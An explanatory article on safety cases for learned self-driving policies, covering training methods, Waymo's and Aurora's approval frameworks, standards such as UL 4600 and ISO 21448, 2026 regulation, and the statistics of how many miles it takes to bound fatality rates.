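# How developers argue that a learned driving policy is safe enough, and why rare catastrophes make the argument hard

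## What a learned driving policy is and what its developer has to show

A learned driving policy is the part of a self-driving car's software that decides where the car goes next. Engineers create it by training a neural network on driving data instead of writing rules. Training adjusts the many millions of numbers inside the network (its weights) until it drives well, but nobody can tell from the weights what the car will do at a given junction. The policy is part of an automated driving system, or ADS. The *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a notice from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, uses that term for the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis.

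Such systems already carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest service in the United States. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that it was in 15 American cities at the end of October, with London and Tokyo planned. A Bloomberg count from September, given city by city in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026), adds up to more than 3,600 cars. In California alone, Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides that month, or some 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its American rivals are well behind. Tesla is expanding a driverless service, but *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* (Understanding Robots) notes that all its robotaxis in California still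 have safety drivers. The same article says that Amazon's Zoox offers most San Franciscans free rides from one storefront to a dozen or so chosen stops. Abroad, *The global robotaxi rollout is accelerating faster than expected* (Jacobs) lists Baidu's Apollo Go in several Chinese cities and WeRide in Abu Dhabi.

Developers call miles with no human behind the wheel "rider-only" miles, even when the car carries no rider. By Hubbard's figures, this was true of 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter.

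### From sensor data to a path

EMMA, a research model built at Waymo, is a simple example of a learned driving policy. According to Vanhoucke's slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, it takes in camera images, a route command such as "turn left" and a record of the car's recent motion. It outputs waypoints, the points the car should pass through next. Other software turns these into steering and braking, and the process repeats a moment later with new data. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows that the model in Waymo's commercial cars also takes in radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and predicts what other road users will do.

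In symbols, a policy is a function π with weights *w*. Given the observations *o* at some moment, it returns a planned path π_w(*o*). Everything the policy has learned is stored in *w*.

Developers disagree about what should lie between the observations and the path. In a modular system, engineers build a chain of separate parts. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the early industry working this way, with separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turns green. In a pure end-to-end system, one network goes straight from pixels to steering commands. If a modular car hits a cyclist, an engineer can check the log to see whether the detector missed the cyclist or the planner failed to account for them. With a single network, there may be no intermediate output that a person can read. But in a modular system, later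 parts can't use information that an earlier part discards, and Waymo now calls that early arrangement unmaintainable at scale.

Tesla is the best-known end-to-end developer. Waymo combines end-to-end training with parts of the modular design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose components pass learned numerical summaries to one another and train together, as in an end-to-end system. The model also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts that other software can check. A separate layer on the car then checks each proposed path. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites the joint training as a reason to consider the two companies' approaches similar.

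Waymo emphasizes how its approach differs from its competitors'. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best AI models still hallucinate. Thirumalai has a commercial interest in saying so, and his remark isn't evidence that Tesla's cars crash more. But a system that explicitly represents objects at an intermediate stage does give its developer something to test besides the final path.

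### Imitation, trial and error, and frozen weights

The oldest way to train a policy is to have it copy people. Engineers record human drivers, and for each recorded moment *t* they have the observations *o_t* and the path *h_t* that the human then took. Training searches for the weights that make the total mismatch small:

minimise over *w*: Σ_t ‖π_w(*o_t*) − *h_t*‖²

Imitating logged human driving works well for ordinary traffic, because the logs contain many examples of it. It works less well for emergencies, because human drivers seldom have them and so the logs contain few examples. A policy that drifts slightly from the path a human would take also ends up in a position no human demonstrated, where its next error is likely to be larger.

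Reinforcement learning trains the policy on a score instead of human examples. The policy drives in a simulator, where it receives rewards for progress and comfort, for example, and penalties for events such as collisions. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ_t *r_t*], over many simulated drives. The simulation has to be closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions change what happens next. Waymo compares replaying recorded traffic instead to stepping into a video in which the other cars don't react to what you do.

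Trial and error lets a policy practise crashes without hurting anyone, which imitation cannot offer. But the policy learns only from what the simulator produces and the score punishes, and rare disasters strain both. Suppose that pulling out early into a gap earns 0.2 points more than waiting, that a crash costs 1,000 points, and that pulling out early causes a crash once in 10,000 tries. The average cost of crashing is 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 points. On this score pulling out early is the better choice, and training will favour it. Even with a much larger penalty, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 tries would contain no crash at all, so most batches would give the policy no sign that anything was wrong. (The numbers are invented; real developers tune their scores with some care.)

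Waymo uses both kinds of training. It says that it once relied heavily on good manual driving, and that its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual data. Software it calls the Critic flags poor driving in those miles, and engineers generate better alternatives as new training data. Waymo then tests the retrained policy in simulation and reviews its safety before putting it on the road. Its "teacher" models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what they do, and a student model drives the car.

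All this learning happens away from the road. Deployed cars normally run fixed weights, which change only when the developer sends out a new software release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes the company's driver as "constantly learning", which is true of the development programme but misleading about any single car. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a paper by Waymo's safety staff (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), treats approval as a decision made at discrete points in time, each for one specified configuration of hardware and software.

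Fixed weights help a developer because the policy on the road is the same one that passed the tests, but they also mean that every car has the same faults. If one human driver misjudges a junction, other drivers will not necessarily do the same, whereas a release that misjudges it will do so wherever the fleet meets the same conditions, until somebody replaces it. The old test results then apply only partly to the replacement, because it is a different policy.

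### Three meanings of "safe enough"

Each developer limits its safety claim to an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which it designed the system. A developer can shrink the domain when it finds a problem. Hubbard reports that Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and went back to them at the end of July.

Perfect engineering would not remove all danger inside that domain, since, as *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out, a car in open traffic carries some risk even when it behaves exactly as its designers specified. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) collects the definitions that the industry takes from its engineering standards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is what remains after the developer has put safety measures in place.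 Risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". The usual top claim for a driverless car is therefore absence of unreasonable risk, which means that society would accept the risk that remains.

That definition contains no number. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo leave targets out of their 2025 paper and say that industry and regulators still have to agree on minimum benchmarks. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, found that release decisions rest on a mixture of requirements, measurements and engineering judgement, with no universal threshold. So when a developer says its car is safe enough, it may have any of three standards in mind.

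The loosest standard is to be safer than the average human driver. Engineers call this a positive risk balance, meaning that switching the system on reduces harm on average. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a hypothetical system for traffic jams, where it assumes that human drivers cause 10 deaths, 140 severe injuries and 750 slight ones per billion hours. A system with lower rates would pass. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so it is a fairly low bar.

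A stricter standard compares the car with an attentive driver. Waymo uses a model of such a driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), and tests whether its system would avoid collisions initiated by other road users, or make them less severe, at least as well as the model does. European-style regulation tends toward a similar standard. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes applying that rule by checking that the system can handle each scenario a human driver can manage safely. Waymo's test is less strict because it grades scenarios in groups, so a good result in one scenario can offset a bad result in another.

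The most demanding standard is freedom from unreasonable risk in each kind of situation, so that good performance in one kind cannot offset poor performance in another. The 2023 Waymo paper gives the reason for this standard, which is that aggregate measures, used alone, may not reveal poor performance in individual scenarios. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that the UN regulation and its EU counterpart both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline, but do not make clear how, in practice, a developer should address anything beyond net accident statistics.

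An invented example shows how far apart the standards can lie. Suppose human drivers cause ten deaths per billion miles, which is about right for American roads, and a new system does this:

| Deaths per billion miles | Average human drivers | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| At railway crossings | 0.2 | 3 |
| Everywhere else | 9.8 | 2 |
| All driving | 10 | 5 |

The system halves the death toll, from ten to five, but at railway crossings it is fifteen times as deadly as human drivers. The developer could exclude crossings from the operational design domain and route the cars around them, which would bring the toll down to about two. Because three of the five deaths could be avoided with modest inconvenience, there is good reason to call the risk unreasonable, even though the total is lower than for human drivers. Deploying the system unchanged would still save five lives, and more people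 die with every month of delay, but that would be a strong argument only if the developer had to choose between this system and human drivers, with no option to restrict where it drives.

All this assumes that the developer knows about the crossings. Three deaths per billion miles is one death per 333 million miles, and Waymo had driven a little over 270 million driverless miles by the end of July 2026, according to Understanding Robots. A fleet could easily drive that far with the fault without it causing a death.

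### Eight thousand years of driving

The same arithmetic hangs over any attempt to show by ordinary testing that a car seldom kills. American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles. For a person who drives 12,000 miles a year,

100,000,000 ÷ 12,000 ≈ 8,300 years

would pass, on average, before one death. A driver twice as dangerous as normal would still need over 4,000 years, and nobody in the passenger seat would notice the difference. The writer at Understanding Robots took five robotaxi rides with three companies in San Francisco, found them all basically flawless, and rightly declined to conclude much from it. At the 4.25 miles that Hubbard gives for an average Waymo ride in California, even a hundred perfect rides come to 425 miles.

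Test fleets accumulate miles faster, but still not fast enough. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 20 years to reach 100 million miles. Waymo (2026) reports more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a fleet exactly as deadly as the average human driver would have about one death every 25 weeks. Over several years, that is a handful of deaths spread across many releases, and it takes some statistics to work out how tightly they can bound the true rate.

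A newcomer is in a worse position because it has no such fleet. Understanding Robots calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, since the public would like to know that a system is safe before it spreads across a city, but the most informative data comes from letting it spread. Private test tracks are too orderly to stand in for public roads, and a system's record with safety drivers aboard may not predict its record without them. Waymo's safety staff acknowledged in 2023 that it would take a number of years to gain high confidence from crash counts and similar after-the-fact measures. The developer has to decide whether to remove the driver before then, so it relies on a prediction based on simulation, closed-course trials and supervised driving, which it sets out in a structured argument called a safety case.

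## How a safety case is put together and approved

Safety cases are older than driverless cars. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to explain in writing why they believed each platform was safe, instead of just following a list of rules. Other industries also adopted the method, often after their own disasters. It suits a new technology because nobody yet knows what the right rules would be.

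UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo use this definition in their 2023 paper. Because a case is specific to its application and environment, one for taxis in Phoenix is little evidence that trucks are safe in snow. Waymo's own case covers its whole rider-only taxi service, including dispatch, roadside help and the remote staff who advise the cars, but not test drives with a human at the wheel.

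### From the top claim to a test result

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the car stops at red lights". Evidence is a record, such as a test log or a crash count. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. The *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, defines the argument as a description of how the evidence, taken together, is complete enough to show acceptable overall safety. Even excellent test results need an argument, because somebody has to explain why those were the right tests.

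The writers start with the top claim and break it down until the pieces are small enough to test. Take pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. One branch of an invented case might run like this:

1. The taxi service, with this release and in this city, poses no unreasonable risk.
2. The car's driving behaviour poses no unreasonable risk. (Neighbouring branches cover the hardware and the running of the fleet.)
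3. The risk of hitting a pedestrian is acceptable.
4. The car yields to pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, at least as well as an attentive human driver would.
5. The car slows down where parked vehicles hide the kerb, detects people who are only partly visible, and brakes in time.
6. Evidence: in 2,000 simulated step-outs, the car hit the pedestrian 30 times, and a model of an attentive driver did so 55 times.

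It may look odd that claim 4 settles for a comparison instead of promising that the car always stops. The reason is physical. A car travelling at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking at rate *a*, needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

to stop. With a half-second reaction and hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car doing 25 mph needs about 14.5 metres. If someone steps out 12 metres ahead, it hits them at roughly 13 mph. At 20 mph it needs only about 10 metres and hits nobody. So no car can promise to stop for everyone at ordinary speeds, and much of the safety in this branch comes from slowing down before there is anybody to see.

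The 30 collisions support claim 4 only if someone also shows that the simulator reproduces real braking, that the 2,000 cases resemble the city's streets, and that the model driver is as attentive as its name suggests. Each of these is a further claim that needs its own evidence. The branch could continue indefinitely, but in practice it ends when the reviewers have no more questions.

For every acceptance criterion (the condition a result has to meet), Waymo's template requires the case to support the claims that the criterion is reasonable and that the test method gives credible evidence of meeting it. Waymo sets these claims out in tables, in ordinary language, with columns for the argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. Other developers draw tree diagrams. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from a British consortium that writes guidelines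 for automotive software, suggests a top-level claim about avoiding harm to people and introduces the concept of risk only when engineers turn to the product standards.

### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 requires a developer to produce a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, and to have it independently assessed. It sets no driving test and no acceptable crash rate. Favarò and colleagues describe its contents as a minimum set of topics and note that it doesn't prescribe how to write or arrange the case. The list makes a developer less likely to overlook pedestrian collisions, but the developer could conform to UL 4600 and still have chosen a poor target for them.

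ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip or a broken sensor. A car can work exactly as built and still do something dangerous, for instance if its camera can't distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Most of the interesting failures of a learned policy are like this, because the network correctly computes the output its weights determine, but that output is wrong.

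Developers following the standard look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour. Favarò and colleagues adapt its reasoning into a causal chain. In the pedestrian example, a parked van hides the kerb (the triggering condition), the car carries on at 25 mph (the hazardous behaviour), someone steps out (the exposure), and neither party can avoid the collision (the loss of control). Harm requires every link, so a developer can intervene or take measurements at any of them. Counting how often the car passes a parked van too fast gives an earlier warning than counting injuries, provided that this behaviour is really linked to injuries.

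ISO 21448 also distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target, the value a developer uses to argue that it has met the criterion. For example, the criterion could be that the vehicle hits pedestrians no more often than human drivers do, and the target could be a stated number of test encounters without a collision. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing can shrink the known hazardous group, but shrinking the unknown hazardous group, which Waymo calls "discovery", means finding situations that nobody has thought to list.

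ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the whole car, manage the training and test data throughout its life, analyse how the component's errors could cause harm, and monitor the component after release. They also write an assurance argument for the component, which would form one part of the car's safety case.

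There is also international guidance for the whole driving system, which Waymo's paper cites in draft. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems*, it covers design, testing and the period after deployment. It exempts systems already operating or under development when it was published, so the companies with the most cars on the road could choose not to follow it.

### Arguing for a component that nobody can read

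A reviewer can trace a requirement for hand-written software to the lines of code that meet it, but can't do the same with a neural network's weights. The argument therefore has to rest on how engineers made the network and how it performed. The best-known method for building such an argument is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. Each of its six stages produces part of the argument.

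In the pedestrian example, engineers would first establish what the network does in the car and which hazards it could contribute to. They would then turn "yield to pedestrians" into testable requirements for the network, such as detecting a person at 30 metres when at least a third of the body is visible. Some of these are performance requirements, and others concern robustness, such as meeting the same standard in rain or low sun.

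The next stage of AMLAS is to check whether the data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Footage from Arizona may not be relevant to London. A set of a million pedestrian pictures is unbalanced if hardly any show children, and if the labellers skipped people who were mostly hidden, the data is inaccurate in cases that matter for safety. In the training stage, the engineers then have to justify their choice of network and show how they tuned it.

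Verification uses data that the training team has not used, because a network can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything general. Finally, the engineers install the network in the car and check that it still meets its requirements when the cameras vibrate and the computer is also running other software.

AMLAS fits a pedestrian detector well because each picture has a right answer, and developers can count how often the network gives it. A driving policy is harder because several paths are usually acceptable, and whether a path was a good choice depends on what happens afterwards. The requirements therefore have to be about outcomes over a stretch of driving, and the verification has to include closed-loop tests. It also becomes very hard to argue that the data are complete when the relevant event almost never happens. AMLAS gives developers a place to record such gaps,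 but it has no special method for closing them.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo has published more about its approvals than most developers. In a 2023 paper, it divides hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from how engineers built the platform, such as a blind spot caused by a sensor's position. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet, and include badly secured cargo and intruders getting into a car. One hazard may call for several kinds of measures. For example, Waymo could address a blocked view by moving a sensor or having the car slow down.

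For behavioural hazards, the paper does not list acceptance criteria. It gives five attributes for checking whether a set of criteria leaves a gap:

- how severe the harm could be;
- whether the car starts the conflict or responds to someone else's mistake;
- whether the test concerns obeying traffic law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions;
- whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state;
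- whether the criterion judges single events or only overall rates.

The paper works through one example, the collision avoidance tests against NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver. These tests cover only conflicts that other road users start and only a system that is working normally, and they give a weaker signal at high severity. Other methods have to cover the rest. The example is useful because it shows where a reassuring result provides no evidence of safety.

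The twelve criteria came in the 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues. They fall into four rough groups:

| Group | Criteria | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation | Hazard analyses, ratings of possible attacks, pass or fail results for each written requirement |
| Collisions | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk; high severity assessment | Simulated conflicts, predicted crash rates against an adjusted human benchmark, tests in scenarios with high potential for injury |
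| Conduct in traffic | Impeded progress; rules of the road; vulnerable road users | Rates of improper stops and strandings, scores and violation rates for traffic rules, expert review of encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Known problems and surprises | Conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety | Bug reports, lists of unresolved risks with deadlines, monitoring of the fleet in service |

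Some of these measure driving, and others measure whether people have done their work. System safety, for instance, counts as complete when engineers have finished the planned analyses and have implemented and checked the resulting requirements. This is useful to know, but it doesn't directly measure how often the car will hit someone.

Two of the criteria are especially relevant to rare disasters. Under one of them, "conservative severity estimates", staff rate a bug by the worst harm it could plausibly have caused rather than the harm it did cause. If a car misses a cyclist by a few inches, they may still record a potential death. Staff learn more from each close call this way, but only if someone notices it.

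The high severity assessment has three parts. Staff check how well their tests cover the foreseeable situations that could badly injure someone, and how the car is likely to perform in them. They also judge how well they are reducing the number of such situations they don't yet know about, for example from the rate at which new ones turn up. This last judgement is qualitative, as it has to be to some extent, so the part of the approval that most directly addresses unforeseen fatal errors relies heavily on expert opinion.

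The decision passes through three levels, all made up of Waymo employees. Each method has an owner, who recommends performance targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides. It also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each round of evaluation so that nobody can quietly lower them after seeing the results.

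The board can approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, release the software to a few cars first, cap the fleet's total mileage, or assign more of the miles to cities that Waymo knows well. If a release might cause as many as one death per 50 million miles, a cap of 5 million miles keeps the expected number of deaths to at most 0.1. The cap limits the harm from a mistaken approval, though it doesn't make each mile safer.

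No criterion automatically outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues write that one failing indicator is seldom decisive, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past. The twelve results go into what they call a qualitative aggregation of risk, because combining such different risks into one number "is not currently achievable".

Waymo approves each release through its safety framework, meaning its methods, targets and committees, rather than by writing a new safety case for the board to sign. In the safety case, Waymo argues that the framework, applied consistently, will keep every release free from unreasonable risk. In Waymo's words, the case "documents and pressure-tests" the framework, so its central claim is largely about a procedure. This makes sense for a company that updates its software often, but the argument then depends heavily on the procedure detecting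 when retraining has made the policy worse.

### Aurora's version

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, published its safety case framework in 2021 as an interactive tree of claims. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The five claims below it are that the vehicle is proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy.

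The two companies' safety cases cover many of the same topics. Aurora divides its argument first by the condition the truck is in, whereas Waymo divides its argument by test method. Aurora also makes trustworthiness a main branch, which is sensible because every piece of evidence in a safety case depends on the people who collected it. Aurora has published more about the structure of its argument, and Waymo has published more about its approval process. Neither has published the complete evidence, so outsiders can't check whether either argument succeeds.

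Aurora also gave its investors a percentage called the Autonomy Readiness Measure, which tracked how much of the case for its first route it had completed. The percentage measures progress rather than safety, since the most dangerous item can still be open when a case is 99% complete, and even a complete case can be wrong.

Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after declaring its safety case for that route finished. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of PACCAR, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora said it didn't need the observer for safety, so the two companies evidently disagreed about what was prudent.

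### Who checks the argument

At both companies, the people who judge the case work for the company that wants to launch. Waymo addresses this mainly by separating roles. Certified safety experts write the case, and they are independent of the staff who developed and run the test methods. Those staff then check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should catch honest mistakes and overenthusiasm, but it offers less protection if the whole company needs the launch. An external assessor who can see the raw evidence would help more, as would a regulator with the power to refuse approval, though outsiders usually understand a learned driving policy less well than the people who built it.

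Independence wouldn't remove a deeper difficulty, because the purpose of a safety case is to show that a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people given this task tend to look for evidence that the system is safe.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The Nimrod had a safety case, much of it prepared by outside companies. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. It also found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years. People may be tempted to make the same assumption about a robotaxi fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles safely.

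Waymo's template tries to counter this with its columns for limitations and counter-arguments, where the writers must name alternatives and explain why they rejected them. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of a safety argument does not show whether the driving system itself is good or bad.

The more systematic remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support might fail. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method called eliminative argumentation, in which confidence grows only as the writers find such reasons and rule them out. They distinguish three targets for an attack, and the pedestrian branch has room for all of them:

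- **The claim.** A road log shows the car braking late for a child who ran out from behind a van.
- **The evidence.** All the simulated pedestrians walk, and none of them run.
- **The step from evidence to claim.** The results are sound, but the test streets had wide parking lanes and the new city's streets don't.

The developer then has to answer each defeater, narrow the claim, or openly accept the doubt as part of the residual risk, a choice that a list of supporting tests would not require. In the last example, the developer could run new simulations with narrow streets or keep the cars off those streets for now.

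Defeaters are probably the best available remedy for one-sided arguments, but ruling out nine of ten known objections doesn't make a claim 90% likely to be true. The tenth may describe a fatal failure, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. People also search better when they gain something by finding defeaters. Waymo notes that having a separate team write the case helps it identify them. Paying outsiders for each serious one they find would presumably help more.

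### Secret thresholds and missing totals

Waymo's paper on its twelve criteria describes what the company measures but not what counts as a pass. In one place it prints the letter X instead of a percentage. Waymo has published elsewhere how it sets some of its targets, and its wish to wait for industry-wide benchmarks has some merit. Two companies can define a collision or a scenario differently, so their thresholds may not be comparable, and developers can end up tuning for a published number.

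Still, those are reasons to publish the definitions along with the numbers. Fixing targets in advance protects against moving them later only if somebody can check, and at present the public can't. Showing the thresholds to a regulator in confidence would address most of the worry about cheating, but the public wouldn't know how much risk the company thinks they should accept.

It is also hard to turn many pieces of imperfect evidence into a degree of confidence. Suppose that a release is acceptable only if twelve claims are all true, and that reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all twelve hold is

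0.95¹² ≈ 0.54,

little better than a coin toss. But the doubts may not be independent. If all twelve come down to the same worry, say that the simulator is unrealistic, the chance is 95%. If the errors never coincide, it is 1 − 12 × 0.05, or 40%. The same twelve judgements are compatible with anything from 40% to 95%, depending on how the doubts overlap, and that is usually the part nobody knows.

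Waymo's criteria overlap on purpose, so that one method can catch what another misses. Treating them as a simple chain and multiplying would therefore be too pessimistic. But several of them rely on simulation, and one flaw in the simulator could weaken all of those at once. Waymo is right not to publish a total that it can't justify. That leaves expert judgement, which is a reasonable way to decide but a poor way to show anyone else that the chance of a fatal error is below some very small number.

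### What the law required by late 2026

The United Nations' vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says both require a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, which the relevant authority can review. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of one of the drafts, says that authorities may demand audits, demonstrations or further tests, but that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

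One set, Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. It was not yet in force in early October. UN News (2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The other set, a Global Technical Regulation, also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It is not binding in a country until that country puts it into domestic law.

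Collision Repair Mag reports that the American group Consumer Reports objected to the missing numbers, saying that a comparison with a careful driver needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria". Britain's proposed guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would instead have each manufacturer explain how it applies the comparison. The approving authority could then see the reasoning, but two manufacturers could still define a careful driver very differently.

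The European Union already had its own approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, its legal database. They call for the system to pass tests and for documentation, close in substance to a safety case, showing that it is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised cars will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and the government was aiming to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. In a non-binding code of practice for trials, the government already tells companies to write a safety case and publish a version of it.

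The United States had no federal regulation for automated driving systems as of a March 2026 review by Sidley. Federal law defines vehicle safety partly in terms of unreasonable risk, but it doesn't require developers to file a safety case. At the end of July, NHTSA began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance, and it will accept them until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case among the guidance's possible chapters.

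California is stricter, because a company needs state permits to carry the public without a driver. Under deployment rules from 2018, a manufacturer had to describe its operational design domain, summarise its testing and certify that it was satisfied its cars were safe. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed a rewrite that would add a safety case to the application.

Regulators are also starting to ask whether rules of this kind suit learned policies. In a paper of 2 October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned the UN's working group that end-to-end systems make it hard to see why a car made a decision, reproduce that decision, or find the root cause of a crash. Japan proposed that the group identify which problems are specific to such systems and then consider amending the rules.

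## How many miles it takes to bound the rate of deaths

The new UN rules and Britain's Act don't settle how a developer should measure whether its car is as safe as a careful human driver. The obvious way to measure the rate of deaths is to drive a long way and count them. The probability calculation is fairly simple, but its assumptions matter more than the arithmetic.

### From a clean record to an upper limit

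Suppose that every mile a fleet drives carries the same small chance *r* of a death, regardless of what happened on other miles. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − *r*, and the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*rn*),

where exp(*x*) is the constant *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. This is the simplest case of the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. More generally, the chance of exactly *k* deaths is exp(−*rn*)(*rn*)ᵏ/*k*!, where *rn* is the number of deaths that a fleet with that rate would cause on average.

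The developer doesn't know *r*, so it asks how high *r* could be before a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the limit comes where

exp(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, after 100 million miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 3 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in America cause about one death over that distance, so the clean record doesn't rule out a fleet nearly three times as deadly.

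The resulting "95% confidence" means that a fleet with a death rate above the limit would have had at least a 95% chance of causing a death during the test. The chance that this particular fleet is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely that seemed before the test.

### The RAND figures

The best-known application of this reasoning is by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research organisation RAND. They used the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Matching it with 95% confidence takes

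3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that.

The number of miles required depends on how much confidence the developer wants. It is about 422 million at 99% confidence and 64 million at 50%. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for vehicle components. That would be a weak test for a whole driving system, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass it half the time.

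A death during the test doesn't end the calculation, but it makes the test longer. With one death, the developer needs the chance of seeing none or one to fall to 5%:

exp(−*rn*)(1 + *rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 4.74.

Dividing by the human rate gives 435 million miles. Further deaths push the figure up in the same way:

| Deaths during the test | Value of *rn* at the 95% limit | Miles needed to match human drivers |
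|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

A developer will probably need the later rows, because many safe fleets would fail the clean-record test. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would cause 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles on average, and would have only a 22% chance of finishing without one. Even a fleet one-tenth as deadly would fail about a quarter of the time.

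Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet must drive before researchers can estimate its death rate to within 20%. A count of *x* random events typically varies by about √*x*, so a 95% interval runs roughly from *x* − 1.96√*x* to *x* + 1.96√*x*. This interval stays within 20% of *x* only if the count is at least (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would be expected to reach that count after 8.8 billion miles.

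Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is about as hard. Suppose a fleet is 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. In 5 billion miles it would cause about 43 deaths on average, compared with 54 for human drivers. A count of 43 is just low enough to reject the human rate with 95% confidence. But a fleet that averages 43 deaths will have more than that about half the time, and then the improvement will go undetected. An 80% chance of detecting it (the test's power) requires 11 billion miles in total, or 215 billion if the improvement is only 5%.

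Larger improvements take fewer miles to show. Under an exact version of the same test, a fleet with half the death rate of human drivers would need a little under 2 billion miles to show the difference.

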